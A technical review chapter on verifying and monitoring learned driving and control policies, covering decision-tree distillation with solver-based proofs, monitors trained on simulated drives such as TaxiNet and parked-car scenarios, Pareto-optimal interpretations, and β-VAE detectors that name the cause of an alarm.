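The team repeated the training five times and scored each policy by how far the automated car got. Compared with ordinary training, training for safety greatly reduced crashes and lowered the score by less than 10%. That drop reflects more cautious driving, not the replacement of a network with a tree. Plinge and colleagues write that the tree matches the network's performance and safety, while Schmidt and colleagues call it safer than the network trained for safety. The stronger claim is plausible because SafeVIPER discards trees that fail its safety test, while the teacher network doesn't have to pass one.

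In individual repetitions, the safety-trained policy had no crashes, even when the other cars changed speed at random. The chapter's conclusion describes this as "perfect safety" in the training environment, but the evaluation is too small to show that. Each evaluation covered 20,000 time steps, or about 500 overtaking runs at the full length of 40 steps. That is too few to rule out a crash rate of 0.6%, which would be far too high on a real motorway.

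### Checking every situation

A proof can rule out crashes that might not occur in 500 runs. The following invented tree decides whether to change to the left lane, based on the gap to the next car behind in that lane (0 to 100 m) and how fast that car is catching up (−10 to 15 m/s). The safety rule is that the car must never change lanes if the other car would close the gap in less than 4 seconds.

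| Gap | Catching up at | Tree's answer | Worst case | Time to close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 20 m | Any speed | Stay | – | – |
| 20 to 100 m | 5 m/s or less | Change left | 20 m, 5 m/s | 4.0 s |
| 20 to 50 m | More than 5 m/s | Stay | – | – |
| 50 to 100 m | More than 5 m/s | Change left | 50 m, 15 m/s | 3.3 s |

Each leaf of the tree covers a rectangle of input values for which the tree gives the same answer. The time to close the gap is shortest at one corner, so checking that corner is enough to verify the whole rectangle. Four checks therefore cover infinitely many situations. The last check fails, but raising the cut-off from 50 to 60 m fixes the tree. The dangerous combinations make up only 0.5% of the possible ones, and probably a smaller share of real traffic, so test drives could easily miss them.

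With five attributes, the rectangles become five-dimensional boxes, but the principle is the same. A neural network doesn't divide its inputs into such boxes, and its output can change along boundaries of almost any shape. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs of a Pong policy could shift before its action changed. This took just under 3 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, a verification program took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

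A policy can be easy to verify and still hard to understand, as with a tree of 769 nodes. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends verification to policies that combine many trees.

### From one moment to a whole manoeuvre

The rule "never crash" is harder to check than a rule about a single moment, because each action changes the situation in which the tree chooses the next one. Schmidt and colleagues therefore wrote logical formulas for how the cars move, how the tree chooses actions and what counts as a crash. They used Z3, a program that solves such formulas, to search for values that satisfy all of them together. Any solution would describe a specific crash. If no solution exists, a crash is impossible in any situation that the formulas cover.

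Bastani and colleagues showed how useful verifying a decision tree can be with a simplified version of Pong. Their 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 trial games, but the Z3 solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. They added one test above the bad decision in the tree, and Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

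More recently, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) automated the repair in *VESPA*, which follows boxes of possible states through time and uses the failures it finds as starting points for further training. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. None of the tested trees with nearly maximal reward could be proved safe for all 200 steps, and for one the proof covered only 27. Because the method slightly enlarges the boxes as it goes, it can wrongly judge a tree unsafe, though its proofs of safety remain valid. Some of these trees may therefore be safer than the results suggest.

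S. Schmidt and colleagues' overtaking proof assumes linearised dynamics, which replace the curved relationships between speeds, gaps and braking with straight lines. The other cars in their simulator brake according to a nonlinear formula, so the proof doesn't fully cover the simulator, let alone a distracted human driver. It also covers only lane-change decisions in one overtaking scenario. Plinge and colleagues say the approach extends to roundabouts and intersections, but they evaluate the trees only on overtaking.

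### Why the proof does not cover the network

The main objection to using such a tree as evidence about a neural network is that a proof about the tree doesn't transfer to the network. If the two choose the same action in 99% of time steps and their disagreements are independent, they will disagree at least once in about a third of 40-step manoeuvres. After that, the network may take the car into states that the tree would never have reached. High fidelity on test drives doesn't solve this, because a proof has to hold in every state.

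In the Pong example, Z3 found a losing position for the tree that the original network handled correctly. Bastani and colleagues add that they have no way of knowing whether the network has other losing positions. Z3 checked only the tree, so it could not have found a fault that only the network had.

The objection doesn't apply if the tree is an exact copy. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) contrasts ordinary tree learning, which is generally imprecise, with tools that represent a controller precisely. Those tools typically start from a table that lists an action for every state, so the tree can match the table in every state. A neural network that takes continuous speeds and distances as input has no such finite table.

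### Driving with the tree

One response is to use the tree to control the car instead of the network. The proof then applies to the actual driving policy, and the network is used only to train the tree. This is the strongest use of Schmidt and colleagues' result, and for a task as small as theirs it seems to have little downside.

Imitating a policy with a decision tree may reduce performance more on other tasks. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree performs poorly if it can't closely approximate the policy it imitates. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, and it still collected 4% less reward than the network.

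Designers can also build a decision tree without an existing policy for it to imitate. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) trains small trees, with simple linear formulas in their leaves, directly by reinforcement learning. *In Search of Trees* (2024) searches systematically for the best tree, given a set of starting states and a list of permitted tests.

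A decision tree that drives still needs a safety monitor. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls its tree "an interpretable controller candidate, not a safety-certified system" and recommends a fallback for out-of-distribution inputs. A tree that drives on a motorway would also need a monitor, for example to detect a third car, because the tree has no attributes for one.

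### Disagreement as an alarm

The other option is to keep the network in control, run the tree beside it and raise an alarm when they choose different actions. The tree then acts as a safety monitor, and the path through the tree to its chosen action serves as the explanation. Kuznietsov and colleagues list surrogate models and interpretable monitoring as separate uses of explainable AI in driving, and this design would combine them.

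The closest proposal is Lukina's (2023) *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, a one-page abstract. Lukina suggests monitoring a learned controller through a simpler, readable abstraction and reporting violations of a safety property to human operators. If the operators change the safety specification after inspecting a failure, the monitor should adapt.

Parts of this already existed. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) had shown that decision trees can approximate controllers trained by reinforcement learning and reveal weaknesses in their safety. In other work, Lukina and colleagues had built monitors that detect when a neural network's internal behaviour departs from what it learned, and had updated them efficiently with human feedback. The abstract proposes combining these parts but reports no experiment with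 the combination. Lukina also concedes that a monitor may not recognise problems outside its specification. On a motorway, a human operator could rarely respond before the lane change was over, so the reports would be more useful to engineers afterwards.

As with the three-autoencoder detector, an alarm triggered by any disagreement between the tree and the driving policy would probably go off too often. Many alarms would come from harmless differences, such as accelerating now or a second later. When the difference did matter, the alarm would not show whether the tree or the policy was wrong.

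The proof offers a better criterion. Suppose engineers have proved that the tree drives safely from every state in a region. The network can then choose any action that keeps the car inside that region, even if the tree would choose differently. If the network's next action would take the car outside, the monitor raises an alarm and the tree takes over. The guarantee holds whatever the network does, as long as the cars move as the formulas assume. Schmidt and colleagues did not test their tree in this role. A trial would have to measure how often the tree took over when the network's action would have been safe.

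## Decision-tree monitors learned from simulated drives

Proving that a car stays safe requires formulas for how everything involved behaves, and nobody has such formulas for a neural network processing camera images in low sun. Engineers can still run the complete system through thousands of simulated drives, record when it breaks a safety requirement, and train a decision tree to recognise the conditions that occur shortly before a violation. The tree's training labels come from the outcomes of these drives, not from the driving function or another monitor, so it can raise an alarm where the driving function is wrong.

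Hazem Torfah, Sanjit Seshia and others, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, have developed this method since 2021. Engineers normally define an operational design domain by hand, as a list of roads, weather and speeds. The group wants to learn the domain's boundary from simulation and have a monitor warn when the vehicle is about to cross it.

### From simulated drives to a tree

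*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes most of the procedure. The group added the last step, a retraining loop, in 2022.

1. Describe the possible scenes in Scenic, a programming language that assigns probabilities to weather, times of day and the positions of objects.
2. Simulate many randomly drawn scenes, and check at every time step whether the system meets the safety requirement.
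3. Discard all quantities that the real vehicle could not measure reliably.
4. Cut the recordings into short windows, and label each by whether the system breaks the requirement within a set time afterwards, the prediction horizon.
5. Train a decision tree on the labelled windows.
6. Run the system with the tree as its monitor, collect the windows on which the tree was wrong (the counterexamples), add them to the training data and train a new tree. Repeat until the tree is good enough or stops improving.

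The horizon has to be long enough for the fallback to work. At 110 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 58 m to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.9 seconds, so a warning one second before it would hit a stationary obstacle comes too late. But a longer horizon makes prediction harder, because more can happen in the meantime.

In the Radboud University bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) restates the group's strict definition of the operational design domain's boundary. A sequence of observations lies inside the domain only if no possible continuation over the horizon breaks the requirement. A perfect monitor must therefore raise an alarm even if only one continuation in a thousand ends in a collision. Cluitmans points out that engineers may prefer to accept such a risk, because otherwise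 alarms would keep interrupting the drive.

### An aircraft that strayed from the centreline

Torfah, Junges and colleagues tried the method on TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway. A controller steers by these estimates, much as a lane-keeping system does. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. In the data from 500 simulations, a window counted as safe if the aircraft met this requirement in at least eight of the ten time steps that began five steps later. The team weighted the training so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations but raise more false alarms.

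The first tree received only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer on cloudy afternoons. The aircraft's own shadow was confusing the network, probably because the training images included few sunny afternoons. Alarms like these are useful because engineers can work out from them which images to collect.

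Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markings 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues trained a second tree on windows of ten time steps that included information about skid marks. This monitor handed over to a backup controller after ten steps on skid marks and switched back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed them. They show the improvement in example runs but give no rates of missed violations or false alarms.

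Nothing in the first tree showed that an input was missing, and the same was true of the missing template in the constrained lane-change network. The team noticed the problem only because the aircraft kept leaving the runway.

### What the vehicle cannot measure

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, the grip of the road and what the other drivers will do next. A real car has to measure or estimate these, and it can't measure another driver's intentions at all. A tree that tests the road's grip may work perfectly in simulation but be impossible to run in the car. Some inputs that a car can measure are still a bad choice. Torfah and colleagues advise against giving a TaxiNet monitor the camera images or the network's own output, because the monitor is there to check them.

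The skid marks are a borderline case. The simulator can supply their location, but a real aircraft would have to find them using the suspect camera, another sensor, or a regularly updated runway map. Torfah and colleagues do not specify which.

If a relevant quantity is missing from the monitor's inputs, that limits how accurate any tree can be. Suppose 100 windows contain identical readings, and 30 of them precede a collision because the road was icy. Without a measurement of grip, any tree must give the same answer for all 100, so it either misses 30 collisions or raises 70 false alarms. A larger tree or more simulated drives won't help. Engineers can label all such windows as dangerous, which makes the monitor cautious. They can also look for a substitute, such as a program that estimates grip from how much the wheels slip.

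### Three scenarios with a parked car

Cluitmans measured how often such trees succeed, although the driving function they monitored was a simple lane-following algorithm, not a learned one. Each simulated drive has one moving car and one parked car, and the tree has to predict a collision one second (ten time steps) ahead. Its inputs are the last five values of the steering angle, of the distances from the moving car's two front corners to the parked car, and of the rates at which those distances change. If the tree raises an alarm, the car brakes. Cluitmans ran 50 rounds of retraining in each of three scenarios, with 2,000 new drives per round.

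- **Same lane or not:** the moving car always crashes if the parked car is in its lane and never crashes otherwise. The tree gets an extra input that states whether they share a lane.
- **Random lanes:** both cars start in the middle of randomly chosen lanes. The tree doesn't get the extra input, and the moving car may stray into another lane.
- **Leaving a parking space:** the moving car starts behind the parked one and has to steer around it.

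| Scenario | Final tree | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with monitor | Drives with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same lane or not | 1 test | 27.40% | 0.00% | 27.40% |
| Random lanes | 9 layers, 213 nodes | 38.40% | 2.50% | 40.15% |
| Leaving a parking space | 9 layers, 415 nodes | 35.48% | 5.40% | 74.13% |

The monitor prevented about 93% of the collisions in random lanes and 85% of those at the parking space. Braking was enough whenever the tree raised an alarm at least a full second ahead, so the remaining collisions were all ones it missed or flagged too late.

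Cluitmans does not report how many alarms were false. Counting them would require repeating each drive without the monitor, but the simulation could not reproduce a drive exactly once the car had braked. Assuming that the monitor caused no collisions of its own, the table suggests that it interrupted 3% to 7% of the drives that would have ended safely in random lanes, and 60% to 68% of those at the parking space.

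Even these figures probably overstate the tree's performance, because the final test reused the drives on which Cluitmans had trained the first tree. On new drives out of the parking space, the alarm rate was close to 100% in some of the later rounds. Cluitmans concludes that the tree overfitted and was better early in the retraining.

Retraining can also teach the tree not to raise correct alarms. When an alarm makes the car brake in time, no collision follows, so a program that labels the window by what happened next will record the alarm as false. Cluitmans labels new recordings by the same rule as the old ones, so the training data may contain this error. The error would make the tree less sensitive, so it can't explain the excess of alarms at the parking space. It is safer to restart the simulation from the moment of the alarm with the monitor switched off, and to take the label from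 that run.

The larger trees also lost much of their readability. A tree with 415 nodes has 207 tests and 208 endings, and Cluitmans considered it too complex to print. It is this complex partly because each test uses a single number. A car 10 m away that is closing at 5 m/s and one 20 m away that is closing at 10 m/s will both collide in two seconds, but the tree needs many cut-offs on distance and speed to treat them alike. Cluitmans suggests trying tests that combine several attributes. Engineers could also divide distance by closing speed beforehand and give the tree the result, which would keep every test readable.

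### How much accuracy a smaller tree costs

An engineer who wants a smaller tree needs to know how much accuracy would be lost. In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) compute all the best compromises and leave the choice to the engineer. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is better in one respect without being worse in the other, and these models form the Pareto front. The trees and error rates below are invented.

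| Tree | Tests | Error rate | On the Pareto front? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 14% | Yes |
| B | 3 | 12% | Yes |
| C | 5 | 13% | No, B is smaller and more accurate |
| D | 7 | 4% | Yes |
| E | 15 | 4% | No, D is smaller and as accurate |
| F | 31 | 3% | Yes |

Most earlier methods, as Torfah and colleagues point out, limit the size and look for the most accurate model within that limit. With a limit of three tests, such a method would return tree B, but the engineer would not learn that four more tests cut the error rate by two thirds. Other methods combine size and error into one score, for example the error rate in per cent plus λ points for each test. No value of λ would select tree B, because it scores better than A only if λ is below 1 and better than D only if λ is above 2.

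The team applied its method to a black-box monitor that classifies when an aircraft's camera system can be trusted. The method produced decision diagrams, which resemble trees except that separate branches can join up again. The explainability score is higher for small diagrams and for those using attributes the engineer prefers. One diagram agreed with the black box on 61% of samples and scored 0.95 for explainability, and another agreed on 94% but scored 0.71. A third, with 90% agreement and a score of 0.89, looks like the best choice for most purposes. It classifies the camera as trustworthy in the morning if the aircraft starts at most 2.5 m from the centreline, and at any time of day if it starts within 0.5 m.

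To find these diagrams, the program writes the rules for a valid diagram as logical constraints. It adds one optional constraint for each sample, which is satisfied if the diagram gives the same answer as the black box. A solver then looks for the diagram with the highest total weight of satisfied optional constraints. Engineers can give dangerous samples a higher weight, which matters because a plain error rate counts a missed violation and a false alarm equally. After finding one optimal diagram, the program only needs to search for diagrams that are more accurate but less readable, or the reverse.

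The search found seven optimal compromises for the aircraft monitor from 333 samples. Half of the searches for a single diagram took under six seconds, and the slowest took over six minutes. The number of samples needed is log(N/δ)/ε, where N is the number of permitted diagrams, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Both ε and δ are 0.05 here. This formula assumes that one of the permitted diagrams reproduces the black box exactly, which is doubtful if the most accurate of the three above still disagrees with it on 6% of samples. Without that assumption, the formula becomes 2 log(2N/δ)/ε², and the same guarantee requires about 14,000 samples, each of which makes the solver's problem larger.

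Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) weakened the guarantee to gain speed in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*. Their program first runs a fast, partly random search for good trees. For each tree found, a solver then checks whether another is slightly better, within margins the user sets. This check can overlook a much better tree, but on several test problems the results came close to the true Pareto front. On larger problems, the program produced trees where the 2021 method had found none.

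### Several trees, or several controllers

Engineers can also train several trees and combine their answers. The Berkeley group tried this in 2023 on a simulated car whose camera network had learned from 99,000 images, taken only in certain weather and at certain times of day. According to Cluitmans, the group combined the trees' answers either by majority vote or by a method that chooses the least risky action.

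If each tree is wrong in 10% of windows and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three trees is wrong in 2.8% of windows and a vote of five in 0.9%. But trees that learn from the same simulator and the same attributes will share many mistakes, and voting can't help if none of them can detect ice. Voting also makes the monitor harder to read, a problem it shares with autoencoders made of trees.

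In more recent work with Torfah and Seshia, the monitor chooses among driving controllers. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, gave a simulated car 15 camera-based controllers. In some tests, each controller had learned only from particular conditions, and in others, all 15 had learned from the full range. The monitor uses the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the distances to other road users to estimate how likely each controller is to break the safety requirement. It selects the safest one, or a slow fail-safe controller if it rates none of them safe enough.

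These monitors use logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, so an engineer can see which inputs raised the estimate. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also trained neural-network monitors on the same amount of data. With specialised controllers, these did worse than the readable monitors, and the researchers suspect that the neural networks needed more data. The result suggests that a readable monitor does not necessarily detect less when training examples are scarce, as they are when each one requires a simulated drive.

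Overall safety was still low. When the specialised controllers covered all the test conditions, the car met its requirement in at most 80% of lane-keeping drives and 70% of drives among traffic and pedestrians. It reached those rates only with many unnecessary switches to the fail-safe controller, which relied on the simulator's built-in lane following, something a real car doesn't have.

### Forecasting violations with deep learning

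Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give up readability and use neural networks to forecast how close the vehicle will come to a violation. If an aircraft must stay within 5 m of the centreline, the safety metric is

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 m

and the aircraft breaks the requirement when y reaches zero. The network outputs a probability distribution of y for each future time step, and the monitor uses the pessimistic end of it. Suppose the most likely value is −0.8 m but there is a 5% chance of more than +0.3 m. A monitor that looks at the worst 5% would raise an alarm, whereas one that used the most likely value would not.

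Sharifi and colleagues compared four kinds of forecasting network on a simulated aircraft and a simulated lane-keeping car. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately in both cases, and they judged its latency and resource use acceptable. In the aircraft study, networks that output the whole forecast at once responded quickly and needed a feasible amount of memory. Networks that forecast one step at a time feed each prediction into the next, so their errors can build up over a long horizon.

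The whole evaluation took more than 7,500 hours of GPU time over 42 days, while Cluitmans trained the trees on a laptop, using much simpler scenarios. Unlike a yes/no tree, the forecast estimates how serious a violation will be and when it will happen, but it doesn't give a reason such as "sunny afternoon". The comparison covers only neural forecasters, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a tree would lose on the same drives.

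The forecasting network needs recent values of the safety metric as input, along with the learned component's outputs. For the aircraft, the metric is its true distance from the centreline, which Sharifi and colleagues calculate from GPS positions. A vehicle that can measure this distance accurately could also check the camera network's estimate directly. If the GPS is off by a few metres, the monitor's main input is unreliable.

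### When the driving function improves

All these monitors learn from the mistakes of one version of the driving function. After an update, some of those mistakes are gone and new ones may have appeared, so the monitor may catch a smaller share of the hazards. Whether this makes the car less safe depends on the number it misses, as these invented figures show:

| | Hazards | Caught by the monitor | Missed | Share caught |
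| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After a good update | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| After a bad update | 40 | 25 | 15 | 63% |

Both updates remove 60% of the hazards and make the monitor look worse, but the good update still makes the car safer. The bad update must have introduced at least five hazards that the monitor can't detect, because removing old hazards can't increase the number missed.

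Terrosi, Strigini and colleagues examined this effect in 2022 by simulating a car with a neural-network controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that training the controller further could make the monitor less effective. In some cases the controller became safer on its own while the car as a whole became less safe, so a test of the controller alone would have shown an improvement.

A decision tree can go out of date when the network it monitors is retrained. In earlier work on TaxiNet, engineers retrained the network on images from clear afternoons, and the problem with shadows disappeared. The tree that raises alarms on sunny afternoons would keep raising them for the retrained network, and nearly all of them would be false. An engineer can spot the outdated rule and delete it, but finding the new network's weaknesses takes another round of simulated runs.

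## An image autoencoder that names the cause of an alarm

The decision tree for TaxiNet could link its alarms to clear afternoons because the simulator supplied the weather and the time of day. A monitor that has only the camera image must infer such conditions from pixels. Even a small image of 320 × 192 pixels contains 184,320 colour values, and an engineer can't interpret any of them on its own. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking. Engineers can't write "stop for pedestrians" as a rule about pixel values, and a rule about laser distances would stop the car for every object, because a laser doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles.

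As with driving signals, different problems can give an image the same reconstruction error. Suppose rain shifts every pixel by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder fails to rebuild the shift. The mean squared error is 0.0025. An unfamiliar vehicle that covers 1% of the image, with an error of 0.5 per pixel, also gives 0.0025. The car may need to respond differently to the two. *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) suggests that a car could switch to a more cautious driving network in rain, but should hand over to the driver on a type of road that nobody has analysed.

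### What plain image autoencoders detect

In *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images*, Mosin, Staron and colleagues (2022) deliberately chose a simple task. They trained autoencoders on images of empty roads and counted any vehicle as an anomaly. They compared two anomaly scores, the reconstruction error and a measure of how unusual the compressed values in the autoencoder's narrow middle layer are. The table gives the AUROC of their best network for each simulator and of the one network they tried on real images from the KITTI dataset.

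| Test images | Empty / with vehicles | Reconstruction error | Compressed values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-SiVIC simulator | 100 / 31 | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| CARLA simulator | 48 / 50 | 0.993 | 0.678 |
| KITTI, real roads | 57 / 31 | 0.613 | 0.471 |

Both scores were close to chance on real roads. The autoencoder had only 266 real images to learn from, and it also made large errors at the edges of trees, which have nothing to do with vehicles.

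Despite the high simulator scores, false alarms are also a problem. With the reconstruction-error threshold set low enough to catch all 31 Pro-SiVIC images with vehicles, 61% of the empty roads were flagged too. A slightly higher threshold reduced this to 5% but missed one of the 31 images. Using the compressed values instead caught all 31 with a false alarm rate of 13%.

Colour strongly affected the reconstruction error. The image with the highest error showed a yellow car, and when the researchers painted the car grey, the image's normalised score fell from 0.246 to 0.101. Removing all colour reduced the AUROC of the reconstruction error to about 0.7. Repainting the car barely changed the compressed values, which still reached an AUROC of 0.87 in greyscale.

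This is awkward for monitors such as *DeepGuard*, which use the size of the error to decide how strongly to react. Above an error of 0.05, *DeepGuard* lets the car recover by itself or warns the driver. From 0.059 it slows the car, and from 0.069 it brakes hard and hands over control. The tests used the Udacity simulator and three driving networks trained only in sunshine, and added fog, rain, snow and darkness. The best version predicted 80%, 84% and 94% of the three networks' collisions and lane departures, and its safety measures prevented about nine in ten of those it predicted. An earlier monitor, SelfOracle, predicted 76% to 81%.

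The false alarm rate was 9% to 15%, although the developers had set the threshold to give 5% on sunny drives. Only 26% to 40% of the alarms were correct. Some of the false alarms came from weather too mild to cause a failure. DeepGuard cannot identify light rain as the cause of an alarm, because it represents fog, rain or a strangely coloured lorry only as a single error value.

### How the β weight separates features

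*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2022) tries to make a single network both detect unusual images and name the unusual feature. It builds on *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2020), which found that an autoencoder's compressed values change when such features change in real street images.

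A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a set of latent variables, each of which is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder rebuilds the image from one random draw per curve. In a β-VAE, training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + β × (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far a variable's curve is from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

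KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A variable that keeps the standard curve for every image carries no information and adds no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3, so using it helps only if it improves the reconstruction enough. β multiplies this penalty and equals 1 in an ordinary VAE. With a higher β, the network tends to concentrate information in a few variables. Storing the amount of rain in two variables would add a penalty for each, which favours one variable per feature.

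But the loss contains no term for rain or brightness, so one variable can still encode both. Rahiminasab and colleagues point out that a network can't reliably learn separate features without some labels or built-in assumptions. If β is too high, the variables encode almost no information, which Ramakrishna and colleagues observed at β = 1.9.

They chose β and the number of variables using a separation score called the mutual information gap. For each feature, the score is the information that the most informative variable carries about it, minus the information that the second most informative variable carries, divided by the feature's total information. The score is 1 if one variable determines the feature and no other variable carries any information about it. A guided search found β = 1.4 and 30 variables in 14 hours. Trying every combination produced the same values but took more than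 seven days.

The best score was 0.0018, which means almost no separation. The most informative variable for a feature carried hardly more information about it than the second most informative.

### Choosing a variable for each feature

The training set consisted of 6,000 CARLA images from eight scenes. To find out which variables respond to rain and which to brightness, the program works as follows:

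1. Put three scenes with different amounts of rain in one group and three with different brightness in another.
2. For each scene, calculate how much each variable's KL changes on average from one image to the next.
3. Measure how much this average varies between the scenes in a group.
4. Use the variables with the most variation to detect anomalies, and the top one in each group to identify that group's feature.

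Ramakrishna and colleagues list the variation for the leading variables:

| Latent variable | Rain group | Brightness group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 20 | not in top four | 0.07 |
| 29 | 0.02 | not in top four |

Variable 2 became the indicator for rain and variable 25 the indicator for brightness. Variable 25 is a reasonable choice, but variable 2 responds to brightness almost as much as to rain. The groups also did not isolate a single factor, since the rain scenes differed slightly in brightness and in the stretch of road.

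The amount of rain is constant within a scene, so step 2 measures how much a variable fluctuates between images. The method therefore selects the variable whose fluctuation depends most on the rain, and it could overlook one that follows the amount of rain smoothly.

### From an image to a named cause

While the car is driving, the program averages the KL of the five selected variables and compares the result with 2,000 normal images that it kept for calibration. The share of these with an equal or higher value is called p. For ordinary images p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for unusual ones it is close to 0. One low value means little, so the program combines the last 20 into

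M = ∫₀¹ (ε p₁^(ε−1)) × (ε p₂^(ε−1)) × … × (ε p₂₀^(ε−1)) dε

which becomes large only if many of them are low. If all 20 are 0.5, the natural logarithm of M is about −2. If all are 0.05 it is 16, and if all are 0.02 it is 29. Finally, the program keeps a running total

S_new = max(0, S_old + ln M − ω)

and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. For the detector, ω is 14 and the threshold is 100. With ln M steady at 29, S grows by 15 per image and passes the threshold on the seventh.

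The program runs the same calculation on variable 2 alone and on variable 25 alone, with a stricter ω of 18 and a threshold of 130. If the detector and variable 2 both raise an alarm, the program reports rain as the cause. If variable 25 also raises one, the program reports rain and brightness. If only the detector raises an alarm, something else is unusual.

Only this last step is readable, as with the three-autoencoder lane-change detector. The selection procedure attached the label "rain" to variable 2, so the label is only as reliable as that procedure.

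### Results in the simulator

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the monitor on a normal scene and four unusual ones: heavier rain than in training, more brightness, both together, and a new road with unfamiliar buildings. In their plots, the variables for rain and brightness raised the alarm in the correct scenes, and neither did on the new road. The F1 score was 97%, and sensitivity to the harder of the two features was 96%. The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, which doesn't affect F1 but makes it unclear what the 96% measures.

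The new road is the most informative test because the monitor has to identify that neither of its named features caused the alarm. Its precision on this test was 46%, compared with about 1% for the baselines. Whichever formula was used to calculate the 46%, the monitor was right less than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the clean plots.

The baselines were reconstruction-based VAEs and Deep SVDD networks, which learn a compact region for normal images and flag anything outside it. Each network learned from variations in either rain or brightness, and two networks together covered both.

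| Monitor | Time per image | Delay before alarm | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β-VAE | 74 ms | 12.6 images | 2.49 GB |
| One Deep SVDD | 41 ms | 11.0 images | 3.2 GB |
| Two Deep SVDDs | 43 ms | 11.2 images | 6.4 GB |
| One reconstruction VAE | 53 ms | 13.0 images | 3.6 GB |
| Two reconstruction VAEs | 57 ms | 12.9 images | 7.2 GB |

Naming the cause adds only 0.23 GB of memory and takes about 9 ms, in parallel with detection. The β-VAE saves memory because it needs no decoder while driving, but it is the slowest monitor in the table. On one processor core, it barely keeps up with the images, which arrive every 77 ms.

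The delay is about one second. The test car moved at 0.5 m/s, so it covered half a metre in that time, but a car at 110 km/h would cover 30 metres.

Ramakrishna and colleagues also project that handling the 38 labels of nuScenes, a collection of real street recordings, would take 11 GB of memory with their design and 137 GB with 38 separate VAEs. Their design probably does use less memory, but their network has only 30 latent variables, too few to give each label its own.

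### What the pressure costs

The pressure towards separate features did not reduce detection here, as long as β was well chosen. Each of these networks used its five selected variables:

| β | Variables trained | F1 | Sensitivity to the harder feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 30 | 95.8% | 63% |
| 1.4 | 30 | 97.0% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 40 | 80.8% | 35% |

In the last row, a modest change in the two settings lost most of the sensitivity, which should worry anyone who wants to copy the design. Using every variable instead of a selection didn't help. It gave F1 scores of 69% to 90% and took about 400 ms per image, far too long for this camera.

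Ramakrishna and colleagues report no reconstruction errors. In principle, raising β cannot improve the reconstruction and may worsen it. The monitor does not use the reconstructed images, so blur in them does no direct harm, but the lost detail is also missing from the latent variables. Small objects are likely to disappear first because they contribute little to the total error. A β-VAE is therefore better suited to detecting changes in weather and lighting, which affect the whole image, than to detecting an unfamiliar object on the road.

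### Real photographs and missing labels

The team ran a small test on real photographs from nuImages, a collection derived from nuScenes. They trained a β-VAE on four scenes that contained both vehicles and pedestrians, then showed it 70 images in which one or the other was missing. The detector flagged 65 of them. It missed the first five, a delay of 2.5 seconds at two images a second. The pedestrian variable flagged 61. On 30 normal images, the traffic variable raised two false alarms.

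The separation score was 0.0006, a third of the simulator's. The paper describes the amount of traffic in the 70 test images both as mostly within the training range and as mostly zero, so it is also unclear whether the traffic variable should have stayed below its threshold, as it did.

Much of the difficulty came from labels. The method needs groups of images that differ mainly in one known feature, which a simulator can produce. Real recordings usually differ in several ways, and their labels often don't record how much of a feature is present, so a person had to choose the cut-offs between groups. An unlabelled feature can still set off the detector, but the method can then explain the alarm only as "something else".

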